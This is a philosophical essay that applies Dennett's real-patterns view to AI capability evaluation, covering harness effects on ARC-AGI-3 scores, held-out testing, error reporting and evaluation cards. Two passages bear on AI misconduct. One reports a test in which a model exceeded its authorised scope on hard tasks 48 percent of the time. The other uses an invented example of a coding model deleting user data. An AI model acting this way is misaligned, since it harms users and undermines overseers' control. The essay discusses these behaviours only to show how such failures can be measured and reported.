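Dennett thought his view was clearer than either label, "realism" or "instrumentalism", and left others to choose between them. Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and offers his own criterion as a more realist replacement. Millhouse's doubt is understandable, because much of the disagreement disappears for descriptions that people already use successfully. A defender of real patterns and a careful instrumentalist can agree on how well "coding skill" predicts a model's results and which rival descriptions it outperforms. If one then calls the skill real and the other calls it useful, that difference doesn't change what either should expect the model to do.

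The disagreement with other kinds of realist is larger. Someone who thinks there is only one correct way to divide up coding skill must say that at most one of two conflicting divisions is right, no matter how well both predict. Dennett allows both to be real. He doesn't have to agree with McAllister that all patterns are equally real, because most divisions we could invent would predict nothing.

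Dennett also differs from some instrumentalists over descriptions that nobody has thought of. He allows for patterns that no one can find, so on his view a model could have a capability that no evaluator has named or tested for. An instrumentalist who thinks a capability is only a tool people use to summarise results can't say this, because people can't use a tool they haven't made yet. This instrumentalist would have to say that the model acquired the capability when an evaluator came up with the description, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

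An instrumentalist can avoid this odd conclusion by saying that a capability is a tool somebody could make. But whether anyone could make it depends on what the model does, not on what evaluators have noticed or find convenient, so the instrumentalist would then disagree with Dennett only about whether to use the word "real".

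## What the position asks of evaluators

A defender of real patterns and a careful instrumentalist would both want a capability claim to include more than a score, whether or not they call coding skill real. To apply Dennett's criterion, an evaluator has to know which results she is describing, which other descriptions are available, and how well each predicts new results. The recommendations that follow apply his criterion but are not his own, since he gives no advice to AI evaluators.

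### Tasks, conditions and harness

A pattern is always a pattern in some data, so a capability claim should name the tasks and conditions it covers. "Good at coding" may be true of short repairs in Python and false of large projects in another language. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the more general the conclusion drawn from a benchmark, the more evidence it needs. When that evidence is missing, they advise narrowing the claim and assessing it again. For ImageNet, they claim only that its scores predict how models rank.

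Instrumentalists would also ask evaluators to report the tasks and conditions, because a prediction is useless to someone who doesn't know when it applies. Realists would want them reported in case something in the test hid the skill. But realists think the model has the skill regardless of how it is tested, so they could leave the conditions out of the claim itself.

The conditions include the harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar two-dimensional games that they have to work out without instructions, and scores how efficiently they play compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.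 Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter.

Those two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results separate the two influences.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
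| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by about 36 percentage points. In the Standard harness, Astra generally did better with more reasoning effort, although it did worse with low effort than with none. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, partly because the scores had little room to rise. "Astra plays better when it reasons more" is therefore a good description of Astra in the Standard harness, but it is nearly useless for Astra in the Provider Adapter.

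OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, since a model that keeps losing the reasons for its moves would learn a game slowly.

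Reporting scores without naming the harness has already misled readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still an enormous difference.

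On the real-patterns view, Astra is a different system in each harness, and each score describes the results of one system. A customer should look at the harness most like the one she will use, and someone comparing models should use the same harness for each. A realist may still ask which score is closer to Astra's true ability. The realist is right that both systems use the same model, so we should expect some description to cover both. One candidate is "plays almost perfectly if it can keep its reasoning", which is short and could be tested in other harnesses that preserve reasoning.

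### Rival descriptions and held-out results

An evaluator should also name the descriptions that she compared with the capability. For coding skill, the obvious rivals are general ability, memory of published answers and a plain pass rate. A model's tendencies may also explain its results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. They imagine a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 1 percent chance of 500. The second option is worth most on average, at 15 dollars, but a very cautious model would take the 10 dollars and a reckless one would go for the 500. They therefore give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and make success likely when a model's tendency $\theta$ lies between them:

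$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Rasch formula, $a$ sets how steeply the chance falls near the limits, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to an ordinary one for capability. In experiments, tendencies estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. A coding model might likewise fail because it starts work without asking a necessary question, or because it never stops asking questions.

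The realist and the instrumentalist would both compare descriptions of a model, but for different reasons. The realist wants to rule out other causes, so he will still want to know which of two equally predictive descriptions names the cause. The instrumentalist can stop once a description is good enough for his purpose. A defender of real patterns has to keep comparing for as long as she claims that describing a model as having coding skill adds something to simpler descriptions.

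The comparison should use held-out results, and the evaluator should report how much better the capability predicts them than its best rival does. The source of the held-out results also matters. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network on images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital to recognise breast cancer that had spread. On new slides from that hospital, the chance that the network rated a random cancerous image above a random healthy one was 0.98. On images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, it was 0.94.

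Philosophers say that a theory accommodates evidence it was built to fit and predicts evidence it was not built to fit. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a network's success on unseen images falls between the two, because training selected the network for patterns that the new images may share. They are writing about models that predict disease, but the same caution applies to evaluators who predict what a model will do. An evaluator who fits a description to tasks from ten software projects, then tests it on more tasks from those projects, may have described only something peculiar to them, so at least some held-out tasks should come from other projects.

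Almost everyone would agree that evaluators need held-out results. An instrumentalist needs them to know whether a description of a capability predicts well, and a realist expects a genuine skill to show up in new tasks.

### Errors, ties and withdrawal

In Dennett's betting example, Jones and Brown both get rich because each allows for his own error rate when he looks for odds. An expected error rate is therefore part of a capability claim. An evaluator should also check whether the errors cluster, because the average error rate can badly mislead a customer whose work falls in the cluster. Jo and Wilson argue that theories developed for human tests treat mistakes as random, whereas an AI model's performance shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the earlier conversation.

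Failures may also look random only because nobody recorded what they depend on. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict how children's lives were going at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 entries scored 0.23 for predicting material hardship. Before concluding that lives are unpredictable, one would have to show that the survey was large enough and measured the right things, and that the entrants had tried sufficiently different methods. An evaluator should have similar evidence before calling a model's failures noise.

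A realist can treat errors as something that keeps the score from reflecting the skill, and leave them out of his account of the skill. An instrumentalist would include them because he also wants to predict failures.

When two descriptions predict equally well, the evaluator should report the tasks on which they disagree. She most needs to test those tasks next, and until she does, customers should treat performance on them as unknown. A realist who believes that only one description can be right would also want to find out which one it is. An instrumentalist might reasonably choose the more convenient description and not mention the other, although a customer with one of the disputed tasks would be worse off.

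An evaluator should withdraw a capability claim when it no longer predicts the model's behavior. A realist can say that the model still has the skill but something is interfering with it. That may be right, but the realist should be able to show it, for example by removing the interference and getting the old results back. An instrumentalist, who treats the claim only as a tool for prediction, would simply replace it.

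Developers should also explain changes to published figures. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered metrics. One was the model's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what has changed whenever they revise a figure. Readers could then tell a corrected mistake from a new test under different conditions.

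### A model report on coding skill

A report along these lines could be quite short. In this example, the model, the harness and all the numbers are invented.

> Model M, run in harness H, can repair faults in Python projects when the repair changes no more than five files. The harness lets it search files and run commands but not use the internet. We gave it one attempt at each task, with one wording. We make no claim about new programs, other languages or other harnesses. We fitted our description to 600 repairs from 30 projects and tested it on 400 repairs from 20 other projects. All the faults date from after the model's training. We expected the model to pass 92 percent of one-file repairs, 72 percent of repairs to two or three files and 35 percent of repairs to four or five. On the held-out tasks it passed 180 of 200, 70 of 100 and 30 of 100. Two of the held-out projects supplied 40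 of the 400 tasks but 36 of the 120 failures. Both use an unusual build tool, but we noticed this only in the held-out results and haven't yet tested whether the tool is the reason. The number of lines changed predicts the results as well as the number of files. Their predictions differ for long repairs within one file, and we tested only six of those. The model never damaged files outside the project in 1,000 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. We will test 100 new repairs every three months. If general ability predicts the results better than our description twice in a row, we will withdraw this claim.

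The evaluators would add a table comparing their description with its rivals on the 400 held-out tasks.

| Description | Bits for the held-out results |
|---|---|
| Bit map | 400 |
| One overall pass rate | 354 |
| General ability and number of files | 305 |
| Coding results and number of files | 272 |

We calculate the bits with the formula for ideal code lengths, using the probability of a pass on each task under each description. For the general-ability description, we suppose that models with the same results in mathematics and reading usually pass 75, 55 and 45 percent of the three sizes of repair. The coding description saves 33 bits compared with the general-ability description. Stating its three pass rates to the nearest percent takes about 20 bits, which leaves a net saving of about 13. This advantage is modest, but it would grow with more tasks because we state the rates only once.

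The details would change what some customers expect. The overall pass rate is 70 percent, but a company whose repairs mostly involve four or five files should expect a rate below 35 percent. The overall rate is also uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points if the 400 tasks failed independently, but it is about 9 when the 20 projects are counted as the independent units.

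An instrumentalist could endorse this report as it stands, but a realist could accept every figure in it and still object that nobody has explained why M passes.

### Nomological networks

Freiesleben wants evaluators to start with a theory of how the capability relates to the things around it. He distinguishes three accounts of what makes a test valid. He thinks Borsboom's realist account is too demanding for language models, because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute rather than merely behave in certain ways. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evaluator has to justify the conclusions she draws from a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives her too little guidance on what a complex capability is. He adopts the third account, from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and defines a capability by its place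 in a web of expected relations, which they called a nomological network in 1955. He calls their account a middle ground between causal realism and pure pragmatism, which puts it close to Dennett's view.

Freiesleben sets out four steps:

1. Draw the network before building any benchmark. Reasoning, for example, might consist of tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and be related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence.
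2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that its questions represent the task and that the model hasn't seen them, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts any practical outcome it is supposed to stand for.
3. Combine the task scores into capability scores, and check whether these correlate across models as the network implies.
4. If they don't, change the benchmarks or the network.

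He would approve of much in the model report, including the recent tasks, the unfamiliar projects and the comparison with general ability. But he would probably object to calling its subject "coding skill", because repairing Python projects is one task and he warns against tests that leave out relevant parts of a capability. He would want separate tests of writing, repairing and reviewing code, as well as a second benchmark for repairs. He would also want the evaluators to state in advance how coding should relate to capabilities such as reasoning. The evaluators could fairly reply that they claimed only what they had tested, as long as nobody shortens the claim to "M is good at coding" in a press release.

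The network would also include expectations that the model report leaves out. People who hear that a model reasons well expect it to have the other abilities that go with reasoning in humans, and writing those expectations into a network lets researchers check them. However, researchers can only check them across many models, so even a network that fits perfectly may not help much in predicting how any one model will perform.

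The two approaches could disagree when theory and results conflict. If a model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either test could be at fault, or the theory linking the two abilities could be. Freiesleben thinks that evaluators should often doubt the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature, though he accepts that a theory of human abilities may need revision for language models. A defender of real patterns would compare predictions. If each test keeps predicting new results of its own kind, she should drop the expected link, however well it holds for people. If somebody adds exceptions to save the link, each one makes the description longer and must improve its predictions enough to justify the added length.

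### The Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card whose four entries state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories of capability.

To show why the entries matter, Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same results from seven open models on eight tasks. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, and item response theory estimated its ability as higher on the first because the questions were harder. The other two theories divided performance into skills. One could attribute a model's poor film recommendations only to a lack of social reasoning. The other could also attribute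 them to a lack of world knowledge, so it gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

Jo and Wilson say that no theory is strictly better than the others and that their scores measure different things. A defender of real patterns can agree that each theory has its uses, but she would ask which one predicts held-out answers in fewer bits. If allowing for world knowledge saves more bits in the predictions than it takes to state, she has a reason to prefer the theory that allows for it. If the theories tie, she should report the disagreement about social reasoning, much as the invented evaluators report the one about long repairs. Jo and Wilson would probably not object. In reply to people who care mainly about real-world outcomes, they accept that performance in use may remain the final test and say that an explicit theory helps clarify what a score predicts.

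They could fill in most of their card from the model report. A higher score means a better chance of passing a repair of a given size, the number of files supplies the structure, and the table compares other theories. But they would reject using a single wording for each task. Benchmark writers tend to phrase all their questions in similar ways, so an error caused by the phrasing may not average out over many questions. The evaluators admit that they used one wording, but that doesn't tell a customer what will happen when she describes a fault in her own words. The evaluators should reword some of the tasks in several ways and report how much the results change. This criticism is also correct on the real-patterns view, since most customers will use other wordings.

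### When the rare failure matters most

Suppose a coding model deletes a user's data in 10 of 10,000 runs (the figures are invented). "It doesn't delete data" is an excellent description of these runs, because specifying the ten exceptions takes only about 114 bits, compared with 10,000 for the bit map. A description that predicted every deletion would save at most those 114 bits. By this measure, knowing when the model will delete data is hardly better than believing it never will, because a lost database counts the same as any other error.

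This is a sound objection to using the bit count alone to decide what to report, but Dennett didn't use it that way. He says that which pattern we prefer may depend on how dangerous errors are, and an evaluator can study the dangerous errors separately. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 runs gave the model access to a live database, and that all ten deletions happened in those runs. Describing the deletions then takes about 47 bits instead of 114, plus about ten to pick out the relevant feature from a thousand, so the link between live databases and deletions is a real pattern. The evaluator can run another 1,000 tasks with live databases, where she should expect about 100 deletions, and learn much more about what causes them.

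A failure may also be too rare to appear in a test. OpenAI reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent of cases. That is a large improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of trials. If a model completed 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million such tasks would lead to about 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, in conditions like actual use.

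Readers can't do this calculation unless evaluators publish the number of trials. The Next Web reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test in Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's testing. They found that the card didn't even give the number of test items.

Deciding whether to use a model takes more than an accurate failure rate. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that decision as a further inference, which requires, among other things, a decision rule that reflects the value of successes and failures. The same rate of deletions might be tolerable for a hobbyist with good backups and unacceptable for a hospital, and evaluators can't infer that difference from the pattern.

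### Outside the tested range

Evaluators often most want to know about conditions that nobody has tested, but a pattern in existing results does not by itself justify predictions about those conditions. For example, someone who had seen only Astra's scores in the Standard harness could have described them perfectly and still had no reason to expect 98.6 percent in the other harness.

A realist who says that Astra has a skill is no better off unless he knows how far the skill extends. To learn this, evaluators can deliberately vary the conditions and measure how success changes as tasks get harder, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a method that makes this easier for large sets of tasks. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much each task demands of each capability. The evaluator then works out how success falls as the demands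 rise, and can predict results on a new task from its ratings.

Such predictions are safest when the new task combines familiar demands in an unfamiliar way, and riskier when it goes beyond the highest demand tested. In the model report, the pass rates fall from 92 to 72 to 35 percent, so we should expect M to pass fewer than 35 percent of ten-file repairs, but nobody has measured how many fewer. If a new task makes a demand that nobody thought to rate, the method won't reveal it. An evaluator should then say that the capability is untested, not that the model lacks it. ARC Prize is similarly careful about Astra's near-perfect score. It points out that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

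Knowing how a system works can justify predictions about conditions that haven't been tested. OpenAI's researchers found their two settings by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, not by collecting more scores. They saw that it was working out each game afresh after every move, and traced this to the harness. That gave them a reason to expect better results in conditions they hadn't yet tried, which they then confirmed.

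Work on mechanisms inside the model could help in the same way. The evaluators of Model M couldn't tell whether the number of files or the number of lines makes repairs hard. Suppose researchers found an internal state that records which names the model has changed, and that it fades after a few hundred lines. If restoring it made long repairs succeed, we would have good reason to expect long repairs to fail even within one file. The evaluators should still test some of these repairs, in case the researchers had misread what the state does.

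A component realist would require a discovery like this before granting that M can repair programs. Few capability claims would now meet that requirement. Freiesleben notes that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as those involving a particular place or simple arithmetic, and that their results for broad capabilities like reasoning are fragmentary. On the real-patterns view, evaluators can report what they have tested before anyone has found the mechanism. But they have most reason to look inside a model when further testing is dangerous or too slow. If researchers knew what leads a model to delete data, they could look for early signs of it in runs that ended harmlessly, and might find a risk that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of trials to detect.
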